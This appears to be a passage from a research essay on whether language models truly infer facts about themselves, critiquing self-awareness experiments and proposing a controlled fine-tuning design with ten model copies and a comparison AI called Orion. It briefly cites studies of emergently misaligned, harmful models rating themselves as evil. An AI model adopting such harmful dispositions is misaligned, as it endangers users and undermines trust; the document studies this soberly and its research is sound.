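The main tests concern ordinary dispositions that nobody deliberately trained into the models. A model probably has few examples from which to learn that it gives in more often on law than on physics, so its failure to know this is weak evidence about whether it could learn "I take risks" from thousands of consistent choices. The correlations also don't measure the overall level of a behaviour, so a model that knew it gave in too often, but not on which subjects, would score zero.

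The results weaken the evidence for self-inference more than they weaken the account itself. A model's description of itself can match its behaviour even if the model would describe AI systems in general, or everyone, the same way. The match counts as self-knowledge only if the model's answer to the same question about others predicts its own behaviour less accurately.

The gambling experiment included part of this control, "my friend Alice", whom the model called cautious only if the training data showed her being cautious. But Alice is a person, so the model may still have learned that AI assistants gamble and people don't.

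Plunkett and colleagues have a stronger baseline because they drew the preferences at random, so a model could not guess them from a general idea of AI systems or people. But those preferences belonged to Macbeth and other characters, so the experiment rules out a generic answer without testing whether the model can learn a fact about itself.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* compares misaligned models' self-ratings with those of their original and retrained versions. The comparison shows that training changed the ratings, but not whether the ratings are about the model itself or about AI in general. A model that had come to regard all AI as hostile would also rate itself as evil. Weckauff and colleagues went a little further by having harmful models rate other models' answers, as well as their own answers presented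 as another model's. The ratings of other models' answers leaned towards the middle of the scale, as did the models' predictions about their own answers. Weckauff and colleagues did not ask the models what AI systems in general are like.

Hao and Ho's work on definitions of "I" comes closest, since they repeated some choices with an unrelated AI system. The results were mixed, and the models didn't have to infer the fact because their training data stated it.

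Nobody seems to have combined these controls with a habit of the Assistant's that the model learns only from examples. Researchers could make ten copies of one chat model and give each a random profile of risk-taking across areas such as money, health and travel. One copy might take risks with money but avoid them with health. The training data would show only choices, half made by the Assistant and half by a second AI system with a different profile, perhaps called Orion.

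After training, the researchers would measure each copy's choices again, because fine-tuning may produce a slightly different profile from the intended one. They would ask each copy how often "you", Orion and AI agents in general take risks in each area, and compare the answers with the behaviour of all ten copies. A copy that had learned about itself should describe its own profile when asked about "you", but not when asked about Orion or AI agents in general. Since all ten copies would have the same pre-training, differences between base models could not explain the result.

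Self-inference also requires the stored fact to affect other behaviour. Suppose a user wants a cautious plan, and the copy can either write it or refer the request to a careful adviser. A copy that has stored "I am reckless with money" should refer requests about money more often than requests about health, whereas a copy that only tends to give risky answers about money would have no reason to do so.
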